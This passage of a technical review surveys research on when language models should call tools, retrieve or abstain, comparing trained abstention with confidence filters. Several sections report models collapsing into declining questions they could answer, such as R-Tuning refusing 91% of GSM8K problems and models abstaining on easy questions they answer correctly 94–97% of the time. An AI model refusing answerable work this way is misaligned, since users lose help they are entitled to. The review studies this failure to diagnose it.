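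The two methods save different numbers of calls, so a fair comparison holds either accuracy or the number of calls fixed. With a lower probe threshold, Qwen3-32B reached 93.2% accuracy with 1,493 calls, while the "sparingly" prompt needed 1,912 calls to reach 93.3%, so the probe was clearly better at choosing which calls to drop. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompt was better. This model often ignored the opening sentence, so the team also tried forcing the format of its reply. That version got 77.9% right with 2,969 calls, compared with 81.4% with 2,868 calls for the prompt.

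The probe can also correct a model that makes too few calls. Llama 3.3 70B did so by default on the three-step tasks, and the best threshold raised its number of calls by 82% and its accuracy from 62% to 80%. In a test with Search-o1, a system that searches while it reasons, the method cut search requests by up to 56% without reducing accuracy.

The labels record only whether a model failed on its own, so the probe can estimate whether the model needs help but cannot predict whether a search will return the wrong fact. The probe also worked on new kinds of task within a group. When fitted on three of the five kinds, it did about as well across all five as a probe fitted on all of them. The team did not report whether a probe fitted on calculations would work for facts.

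### Fine-tuning on labelled examples

A developer who can retrain a model can try to teach it when to use memory and when to use a tool. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each training question into steps, label each step as one for memory or for a tool, and give a reason for the label. They then fine-tuned five models on the results. The labels reflect which kinds of step are hard for language models in general, and the team did not test each model on each step. The models therefore learned to choose by type of step, much as the models with built-in lookups learned to look up every birthday.

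Training cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls per question from 1.93 to 0.88 on competition maths of the kind used in training, but its overuse rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. Each question counts once towards that rate however many calls the model makes, so the training seems to have removed mostly repeated calls. On GSM8K, which the team left out of training, the overuse rate fell from 66% to 38%, and accuracy stayed at 83%.

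The method in *ConfQA* (2025), from Meta, uses labels that depend on what the particular model knows. The team put questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, to Llama 3.1 70B. A larger model marked the answers. If the answer was right, the training label was the correct answer, and otherwise it was "I am unsure about the answer". Each prompt also contained the instruction "answer only if you are confident". About 3,000 examples were enough. The table compares the original model with the trained one using that instruction:

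| Test set | Original model answers (%) | Right when it answers (%) | ConfQA answers (%) | Right when it answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78 | 67 | 37 | 86 |
| IMDb (films) | 66 | 68 | 37 | 89 |
| CRAG (mixed questions) | 84 | 70 | 44 | 90 |
| SimpleQA | 56 | 36 | 7 | 70 |

If the trained model had withheld answers at random, the second and fourth columns would be equal. It therefore learned which answers to withhold, and it did so even on three datasets it had not trained on. On CRAG, ConfQA answered 44% of the questions and was right on 90% of those, while R-Tuning, an earlier method trained on the same source, answered 45% and was right on 70%.

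However, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly fell sharply, from 20.0% to 4.9% on SimpleQA and from 58.7% to 39.4% on CRAG. This would be a serious drawback in a model with no other source of information. With a search tool, an unnecessary "I am unsure" leads only to an unnecessary search, so the Meta team uses the reply to decide when to retrieve information.

This design always sends questions about changing facts to retrieval. For other questions, the model and the retrieval system start at the same time. If the model answers, the system stops the retrieval and uses that answer. If the model is unsure, the system waits for the retrieved text.

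| | SimpleQA: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Median time (ms) | CRAG: right (%) | Wrong (%) | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 20.0 | 35.9 | 480 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 480 |
| Retrieval on every question | 78.1 | 10.5 | 1,900 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 1,900 |
| Retrieval when ConfQA is unsure | 77.2 | 11.5 | 1,802 | 62.3 | 23.5 | 1,278 |

ConfQA answered 44% of the CRAG questions and 7% of the SimpleQA questions from memory, so those are roughly the shares of retrievals it could stop. A system that skipped the same shares at random and used the original model's answers instead should get about 60% right on CRAG and 74% on SimpleQA. ConfQA's choices raised accuracy two or three points above that. CRAG is a lenient test, however, because retrieval on every question added only 2.4 points to the original model's score, so skipping it can do little harm. The design saves more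 time than money, since a search engine may already have handled a request by the time the system stops it.

### Rewards for each decision

More recent methods train a search agent, which can search several times before it answers. Search-R1, the basic method, rewards the agent only for a correct final answer. Three studies from 2026 add a training signal about the choice of source. Their main results are all on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

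*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) sorts training questions by whether the model's memory is reliable and whether the retrieved evidence is reliable. Memory counts as reliable if at least 60% of the model's unaided answers are right, and evidence does if its quality score passes a threshold.

| | Evidence reliable | Evidence unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reliable | Combine the two | Trust memory |
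| Memory unreliable | Trust the evidence | Decline to answer |

The bottom right corner matches the lookup rule for questions where p and q are both low.

KbPO, an earlier method by the same group, used this grid only to set rewards. KbSD adds a teacher, which is the same model with a hint in its prompt. The hint includes the reliability scores and the correct cell of the grid. The teacher writes out its reasoning, and training pushes the model, which does not see the hint, to give each token about the same probability as the teacher does. The reward has four parts: the quality of the final answer, valid use of the search tool, behaviour that fits the cell, and a penalty for declining a question that the model could have answered.

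Feng and colleagues report what they call an unreliability rate:

unreliability = 1 − (answer score + share of questions declined)

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41%, compared with 58% for KbPO and 69% for Search-R1. But a program that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, because the formula counts a refusal the same as a right answer. Some of the baseline methods never trained a model to decline. KbSD may well choose better, but the combined score doesn't show whether the improvement comes from better choices or more refusals. The main results also leave out the number of searches, and in one of the team's examples the model searched ten times for an answer that was already in the question.

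Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare what an agent does at each step with its own estimate of whether it can answer. During training, they ask the model separately to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question confidently, given what it has read so far. The score is

belief = P(Yes) − P(No)

A step is consistent if the belief is above zero and the agent answers, or if the belief is below zero and the agent searches. The reward is

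reward = correct × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns nothing however consistent the steps. At each step the prompt also suggests searching or answering, at random, and the agent has to check the suggestion before it acts.

Qi and colleagues call a search an over-search when the model's belief was above zero. This differs from the usual definition because an overconfident model can be perfectly consistent and still answer when it should have searched. The comparison of 7-billion-parameter agents averages results over seven question sets. It includes HiPRAG, which uses another language model to judge whether each step was necessary, and GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps by comparing different attempts at a question.

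| | Right (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 39.6 | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 42.9 | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 43.9 | 1.25 |
| MetaRAG | 45.4 | 1.74 |

MetaRAG is more accurate than the first two and searches less, but it searches 39% more than GiGPO for a gain of 1.5 percentage points in accuracy. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the extra searches are worthwhile only when the penalty for each search is less than about 0.06 points. The evidence for the belief score itself comes from a separate test with the 3-billion-parameter model. Adding the consistency reward cut that model's average number of searches by a quarter, from 2.14 to 1.60, with almost no loss of accuracy (41.9% to 41.7%).

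Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, give each decision a score of its own. An agent reasons in steps, and each step ends in a short conclusion, such as the name of a film's director. The team first measured how well the model's token probabilities predict whether a conclusion is right. Their measure of uncertainty is the average loss per token of the conclusion. They took 50,000 points in the agent's reasoning, sampled 32 conclusions at each without the latest search results, and fitted a curve f that converts average uncertainty into expected accuracy. They call the result R, for reliability. The two kinds of decision then earn different scores:

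- A step without a search earns R − r, where r is a fixed reference, the reliability at the average uncertainty in the calibration data. Going ahead on a shaky conclusion therefore earns a negative score.
- A step with a search earns R with the retrieved passages minus R without them. A search that changes nothing earns about zero.

The total reward is the reward for a correct and properly formatted answer plus 0.2 times the average of these scores. Unlike MetaRAG's bonus, this average also counts when the final answer is wrong. The score for searching assumes that passages which make the model more confident also make it more accurate, but a plausible but wrong passage could raise confidence without improving accuracy. On 10,000 pairs of conclusions with and without the retrieved text, larger gains in R went with larger gains in accuracy, as judged by another model.

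The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 69.3% accuracy and 1.64 searches per question, compared with 67.2% and 1.76 for HiPRAG. The agent made 21% fewer searches on questions that need one fact and 7% more on questions that need several. These accuracy figures are not comparable with MetaRAG's, because Sun, Wu and Mao accept any answer that contains the correct phrase, while Qi and colleagues require an exact match. In an ablation on the 3-billion-parameter model, adding only the score for not searching raised accuracy from 61.2% to 63.4%, and adding both scores raised it to 65.9%.

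### New datasets

Qi and colleagues, like Sun, Wu and Mao, trained their agents on Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Five of their seven test sets were not used in training. But those five also consist of factual questions, and the agents search the same Wikipedia passages, so this is a mild test of whether the training transfers.

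MetaRAG beat GiGPO on all five sets, by 0.4 to 2.1 points with the larger model. The gain was smallest on PopQA, where MetaRAG made 1.85 searches per question instead of 1.14. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so MetaRAG's 0.8-point lead there is a difference of one question.

The agent of Sun, Wu and Mao also did better than HiPRAG on all five datasets, but the team had used training questions from three of them to fit the curve f, so only PopQA and Bamboogle were entirely new. On PopQA, the agent got 66.8% right with 1.21 searches per question, against HiPRAG's 63.2% with 1.57. Plain RAG, which searches exactly once on every question, got 65.7%. Learning when to search therefore added about one point over plain RAG on PopQA, where the subjects are often obscure and a search is usually needed.

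SMART's results on new factual questions have a similar weakness. On MINTQA, which asks about recent and obscure facts, the trained Llama 3.1 8B got 30% right instead of 16% and made 1.1 searches per question instead of 4.0. Each question needs at least one search, so a model that always searched exactly once would have a similarly low search count.

Qi and colleagues also tested their agents on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are harder, further from the training data, and require long searches through many documents. MetaRAG answered 3.5% correctly and GiGPO 2.7%, while an untrained model with 32 billion parameters answered 3.6% correctly. With accuracy this low, the differences reveal little about when the models choose to search.

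Qi and colleagues also tested whether training made the model's uncertainty better at separating questions it can answer from questions it cannot, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.5. Search-R1, HiPRAG and GiGPO all lowered the score, and MetaRAG raised it to 60.2. Most of MetaRAG's gain in accuracy must therefore come from something other than this improvement, such as more effective use of searches.

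## Experiments that train models to say they do not know

When a model cannot look a fact up, developers can train it to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, or they can let it answer everything and use separate software to withhold the answers that look least reliable. Training a model to abstain is worthwhile only if it results in fewer wrong answers than filtering does at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), and most studies of such training do not make this comparison.

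### Labelling the questions a model gets wrong

R-Tuning, a method from 2024, finds the training questions a model gets wrong and teaches the model to express doubt about them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, built a version of R-Tuning to compare with their own method. They had a model answer each training question 256 times and changed the label to "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. Otherwise, they kept the correct answer as the label. They then fine-tuned the model on these labels.

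The labels describe the model before fine-tuning and stay the same even as training changes which facts it can recall. The cutoff is also a problem, because a question that the model answered correctly once in 256 tries keeps its ordinary label. Training then pushes the model to state a fact it can hardly ever recall. Wei and colleagues added these labels to their own reward-based method, giving extra reward for declining questions labelled as unknown. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model changed.

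On four sets of factual questions without retrieval, R-Tuning cut the coverage of Llama 3.1 8B from 85% to 53%, but the model's risk stayed at 62–63%, so R-Tuning did no better than withholding answers at random. The risk of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 73% to 54%, but it then answered only a fifth of the questions. Models also learned to decline questions they could answer. On GSM8K's school maths problems, a model that had scored 83% declined 91% of the questions after R-Tuning and got 2% right. ConfQA, which used similar labels, was much better at choosing which factual questions to decline.

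### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels, because a grader scores whatever the model writes at each point in training. Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model answers a question several times, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

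Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Wei and colleagues compared two rewards. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, while the ternary reward gives 0 for an abstention. The advantages for three groups of four answers would be:

| Group | Reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
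| 1 abstention, 3 wrong | Two-valued | – | 0 | 0 |
| | Ternary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | Two-valued | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| | Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | Two-valued | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Ternary | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

The two-valued reward gives an abstention the same score as an error. In the first group, every answer gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from it. The ternary reward always scores an abstention higher than an error. The abstention's advantage is positive when the group has more wrong answers than right ones and negative when it has more right ones, which matches the threshold rule for a penalty of 1.

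Wei and colleagues call training with the ternary reward TruthRL. They trained on questions from CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The averages for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieval** | | | | |
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 63 |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 63 |
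| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |
| **With retrieval** | | | | |
| Original model | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 59 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | 55 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 48 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 30 |

Without retrieval, R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about equally often, so their risks can be compared almost directly, and TruthRL's was far lower. TruthRL also gave almost as many right answers as the original model. If the original model had withheld answers at random until its coverage matched TruthRL's, its share of right answers would have fallen from 32% to about 19%.

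However, these results do not show how much of the improvement came from declining questions the model would have answered wrongly. The two-valued reward does not train the model to decline, but with retrieval it still raised the share of right answers from 38% to 52%. TruthRL's training also rewards right answers, so it probably made the model better at answering. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two things, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 40% to 17%. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in right answers, from 50% to 69%, while abstentions rose only from 11% to 15%.

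The method depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues graded answers with simple rules instead of a language model, the trained model got nothing right, answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and declined the rest. Simple rules tend to reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. This makes questions look harder than they are, which may be why the model declined most of them.

### Why models end up declining too much

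Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, studied early training with the ternary reward on Natural Questions, where Llama 3.1 8B starts out wrong 55% of the time. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, most contained only abstentions and errors, like the first group in the table of advantages. Every such group makes abstention more likely before the model has had time to improve its answers. In a run with 64 questions per batch, the model soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then had the same reward, so their advantages were 0 and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap. Larger batches made it less severe.

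Lowering the reward for abstaining does not help in these groups. If an abstention earns −0.9 instead of 0, the first group's advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when training Qwen2.5 7B with different abstention rewards. At −1, the same reward as for an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward to −0.75, −0.5 and 0 made little difference. Under the threshold rule, the model would have declined only when p was below 0.05 for a reward of −0.9, and below 0.5 for a reward of 0.

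They also trained three models on three datasets with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for saying they do not know, which raise the threshold for answering from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage (the share of questions answered) varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of the PopQA questions with the reward of −0.5 and 46% with +0.5, although the higher reward should have made it answer fewer.

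A model can also stop abstaining altogether. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 for an abstention. On competition maths, which Llama 3.1 8B mostly gets wrong, an abstention reward of 0.5 or more drove its abstention rate to 100% during training. Qwen3-8B mostly gets the same problems right, and its abstention rate stayed near 0%. The reward is sensible for a single question, since at 0.5 an abstention has a negative advantage exactly when more of the attempted answers are right than wrong. But learning to decline one question seems to make a model more likely to decline others.

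### Why a collapsed model does not recover

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the logarithm of the odds, s/(1 − s). Training adjusts v. The push from the reward is

s(1 − s) × [p − (1 − p)L]

The part in square brackets is the average value of answering, as in the threshold rule. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the model almost always answers or almost never does. So once a model has learned to decline, training does little to make it answer, even on a question it would get right.

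Developers usually add a penalty, known as the KL term, for moving away from the starting model. They expect it to prevent extreme changes. But its pull towards the starting value v₀ is proportional to

s(1 − s) × (v₀ − v)

and contains the same vanishing factor. Take a model that starts out answering 90% of the time. When s has fallen to 0.5, the pull is 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.55. When s has fallen to 0.0001, the model is much further from its starting point, but the pull is only 0.0001 × 11.4, or about 0.001.

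In this analysis, a model collapses only if answering every question would lose points on average and the model's decisions on different questions depend on a shared, limited signal. A model that could decide each question separately would settle close to the threshold rule. As a model collapses, its average reward rises towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement.

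Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually gets right, and hard questions, which it usually gets wrong. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, measured on 500 new easy questions, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Learning to decline the hard questions had therefore made it decline the easy ones as well.

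A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, even though it already declined about half of the questions it could answer. It recovered after about 6,000 steps, but many training runs would end before then. Che and colleagues had chosen the questions so that answering everything would lose points. They also made the model's first token determine whether it declined, and did not test refusals in free text.

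Their analysis also shows that GRPO can cancel the effect of a heavy penalty for errors. If a group of eight responses has seven abstentions and one wrong answer that loses 9 points, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had lost 1 point. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever p, its probability of being right, is above 0.5, although the threshold for a penalty of 9 should be 0.9.

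TruthRL already uses a penalty of 1, so this distortion does not change its threshold. Its training questions may also have been easy enough to avoid a collapse. With retrieval, the original Llama got 49% of CRAG questions right and 44% wrong, so answering every question would have gained points overall. In that setting, Wei and colleagues found that abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) also produced a range of distinct models by varying the penalty for errors on logic puzzles. The reward can therefore control the abstention rate in some conditions, but not reliably.

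### Rewards that change during training

In KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, the reward for an answer depends on whether any answer in its group is right. If so, a right answer earns +1, and an error or abstention earns −1. If not, an abstention earns +1 and an error −1. To avoid the trap, the first stage of training scores half of the questions with a two-valued reward that gives nothing for an error or an abstention. Using that reward for all the questions in this stage failed because the model stopped abstaining and later produced no abstentions to reward.

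The results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions were:

| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 59 |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 44 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 25 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 28 |

KARL answers 13 more questions in every hundred than the model with the ternary reward, with about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones. If an error loses 1 point, KARL scores 26 points per hundred questions and the ternary model scores 23. If an error loses 3 points, KARL scores −7 and the ternary model scores just above 0. These figures do not show that KARL is better at separating what it knows from what it does not.

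KARL's reward also favours some poor guesses. If the model gets a question right on one try in five, a group with seven attempts and one abstention will contain at least one right answer 79% of the time. In those cases, KARL penalises the abstention as if it were an error.

Pan and colleagues first tried putting TIAR's abstention reward, 1 − 2p, directly into GRPO. This raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal from the few right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points. They now compute the usual advantages, then add 1 − 2p to the advantages of abstentions.

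Pan and colleagues tested TIAR on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 test sets. Some of its questions have false premises or missing information, so it tests much more than whether a model recognizes the limits of its memory. TIAR beat the ternary reward on 17 of the 31 sets, by a measure that counts both missed and needless abstentions. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on 17 or more sets over a third of the time. Each model was also trained only once, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

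UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention gets the advantage of a right answer multiplied by a factor that rises with the number of errors and falls as abstentions become more common. This prevented extreme behaviour. On the maths problems, Llama answered 61% and got 28% of those right, compared with 19% for the original model. Without the changing factor, Llama declined to answer about 80%.

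But the factor does not follow the threshold rule. In a group of eight with six right answers, one error and one abstention, the factor is about +0.33, so training still encourages the model to decline a question that it nearly always gets right. UCPO also discards any group that does not contain both a right and a wrong answer, which removes the questions a model always gets wrong. Those are the questions it most needs to learn to decline. This may be why UCPO did badly on obscure facts when Zhang and colleagues tested it. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO answered 41% of the questions, and 72% of its answers were wrong.

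### Better answers or better abstentions

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why TruthRL has a lower risk than the model it starts from. They split the risk at a given coverage into parts:

risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here c is the coverage, and r₀ is the share of all questions that the starting model got wrong. A, the answering ability, is the number of errors that training corrected minus the number it introduced, divided by the number of questions answered. D, the distinguishing ability, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

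Suppose the starting model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. The trained model declines 500 questions, 420 of which the starting model got wrong, so D is 0.84. That leaves 80 errors among the 500 answered questions. If training also corrected 30 of these without introducing any new errors, A is 0.06 and the risk is 1 − 0.06 − 0.84 = 0.10. A filter leaves the answers unchanged, so its A is always 0, and it can lower risk only by better selecting which answers to withhold.

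They compared TruthRL with filters on the untrained starting models at matched coverage. The test covered Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, all without retrieval. Each filter used a different confidence estimator:

- The simplest took the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. On average, 59.5% of the answers it withheld were wrong.
- Another, called P(True), asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of the word "True". This raised the figure to 74.8%.
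- Semantic entropy had the model answer ten more times, grouped the answers by meaning and measured how spread out they were. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. This filter reached 84.6%.

The figure for TruthRL was 84.3%. By this measure, training the model to abstain made it no better at choosing which questions to decline than a good filter on the untrained model. TruthRL still had a lower risk (26.9%, compared with 31.3% for semantic entropy) because its answers were better; its answering ability averaged 5.1 points.

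### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train only for accuracy and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with the two-valued reward. They filtered the results with semantic entropy or with a probe fitted to the model's hidden state at the end of its answer. The table gives the mean risk over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with the filters set to match the coverage of each method in the first column:

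| Method trained to abstain | Its own risk (%) | Untrained model, semantic entropy (%) | Accuracy training, semantic entropy (%) | Accuracy training, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 25.5 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9 | 31.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter applied to a model with no extra training. TruthRL did much better. Across TruthRL's three abstention rewards, training for accuracy and filtering with a probe still had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. With semantic entropy instead of the probe, the mean risk was only 0.2 points lower.

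Nearly all of the probe's lead over TruthRL came from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. On that model, the probe won all nine comparisons, by 5 points on average. On the other two models, it did about as well as TruthRL, winning 8 of 18 comparisons with a mean risk 0.3 points higher.

Even where the filter and TruthRL perform equally well, the filter has a practical advantage because a developer can change its threshold at any time. The same model can then serve both a user who wants a best guess and a hospital that would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Changing TruthRL's abstention rate requires retraining, which barely changed its coverage in these tests.

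Accuracy training raised accuracy in every case, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own confidence less informative, especially for Llama. The probe degraded less because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. A team that retrains its model but keeps its old filter could lose part of the benefit.

### New thresholds and a change of dataset

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested both approaches differently, using Qwen3-14B. Each prompt states a confidence threshold, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above that threshold. They trained the model at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85.

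The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of extra weights, trained on 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer is right. The baseline was a P(True) filter on the original model, adjusted so that its probabilities matched the actual rate of right answers. On new TriviaQA questions, over the two test thresholds, the selector raised average coverage (the share of questions answered) from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut risk (the share of those answers that were wrong) from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because coverage rose, the lower risk cannot come from answering fewer questions.

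They also tried several changes to reinforcement learning, including larger groups, practice at several thresholds and a penalty tied to the stated threshold. None consistently improved the results, but each run used only 504 questions, and a larger run might turn out differently. The selector was trained on four times as many questions.

When Terven and colleagues moved the selector to Natural Questions without refitting it, it still beat the P(True) filter but averaged less than 0 points, so declining every question would have scored higher. Zhang and colleagues did not face this problem because they trained a separate model and fitted a separate probe for each dataset. The failure on Natural Questions is more relevant to deployed assistants, whose users do not draw their questions from a known dataset.

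Abstention learned in training may carry over to new datasets better than a filter does. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Its risk fell from 44% to 9% as its coverage fell from nearly 100% to 43%. It answered 39% of all questions correctly, compared with 24% for the original model with answers withheld at random to match that coverage. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Terven and colleagues compared a filter with a model trained to abstain at matched coverage on a dataset new to both, so it is unclear which copes better with unfamiliar questions.

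### What could still favour training the model to abstain

A filter that judges finished answers cannot save the computation used to produce them, and semantic entropy adds more by requiring ten more answers to each question. A model that can decline early could save a lot of computation on hard problems, where it may otherwise write thousands of words of reasoning and still be wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a training method that rewards refusals and reduces futile reasoning on problems beyond a model's ability, while preserving its performance on other tasks. Another paper with the same title analyses when to abandon an unpromising line of reasoning partway through. But saving computation may not require training the model to abstain, since a probe could also read its hidden state before it finishes.

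Zhang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding a probe to Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL, to withhold some of the answers the model would otherwise have given. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a probe at low coverage, but it did worse at higher coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about equal. The combination can never answer a question that the TruthRL model has declined. It might suit a developer who needs very few errors and can accept many refusals.

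The case for filtering also relies on short answers to single questions. A filter that accepts or rejects a whole response is poorly suited to a two-page report with one doubtful date, where the writer should leave out only the date. A model trained to recognise when it is uncertain might do this as it writes, but rewards based on whether each response is right, wrong or declined are not designed to teach this skill. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on models larger than 8 billion parameters, with retrieved documents, or in agents that work through many steps.

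## Confidence inside the model and in its words

A filter and a model trained to abstain both rely on the network's internal state differing between questions the model can answer and questions it cannot. Probes have found such differences in hidden states. Users benefit only if these differences also change what the model writes, and if users then treat the doubtful answers with more care.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

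In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced part of this process in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the network's activity down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable idea such as a sport or a first name. One group of features, labelled "can't answer", leads the model to apologise and say that it lacks the information. These features are active by default whenever someone makes a request to the assistant, so the model declines to answer unless something suppresses them.

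Familiar names suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers turned the "can't answer" features down, and the model replied "Basketball". The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin had no such effect, and the model replied with an apology. When the researchers directly turned up the "known answer" features, the model gave Batkin a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

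But a model can have features for a person's name without having the fact a question asks for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention. Mallen and colleagues' popularity rule has the same weakness, because a model can lack a particular fact about a popular subject.

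Another group had earlier found directions in a model's hidden state that separate known from unknown people and things. These directions existed before the model was trained as an assistant. Changing them in the trained assistant made it refuse questions about known subjects or invent details about unknown ones, so the assistant training may have reused an existing signal.

The Anthropic team reported on only a handful of prompts, and had to change the features by much more than their usual activity to get these effects. Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer. The team concluded it had found only part of the mechanism.

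### Turning parts of the network up and down

A probe, such as Sun and colleagues' probe for tool need, shows that a hidden state contains information, but the model may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change only one part of the network and see whether the output changes. If it does, that part can affect the output, but it may not drive the model's behaviour in normal use, especially if the change was large.

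In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) intervened in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their test questions could be answered. The others were about unsolved problems or future events, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or required a missing document.

Before a model writes anything, it scores every token that could begin its reply. The team took the highest score among tokens that start an answer and subtracted the highest among 17 tokens that start an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply gave an answer or admitted ignorance 97.6% of the time.

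Many components of the network contribute to the margin. Attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers add their outputs to a running total, from which the network finally computes its scores. The team put an adjustable gate on 72 to 87 of these components in each model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to close every gate and once with pressure to open them all. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These components made up about 5% of a typical model.

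To test what the components do, the team multiplied their outputs by up to 3. The averages for the ten models at the highest setting were:

| | No change | Abstention components × 3 | Commitment components × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions answered (%) | 29.6 | 19.7 | 41.8 |
| Answerable questions declined (%) | 32.0 | 41.5 | 21.0 |
| Wrong decisions, average of the two rows (%) | 30.8 | 30.6 | 31.4 |

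Amplifying the abstention components cut wrong commitments by a third, but needless refusals rose by almost as much, and the overall share of wrong decisions hardly changed. The intervention made the models decline more often without making them better at choosing which questions to decline. Wrong commitments fell from 38.0% to 14.7% in Qwen 3.5 4B, but only from 43.3% to 40.9% in Gemma 3 4B.

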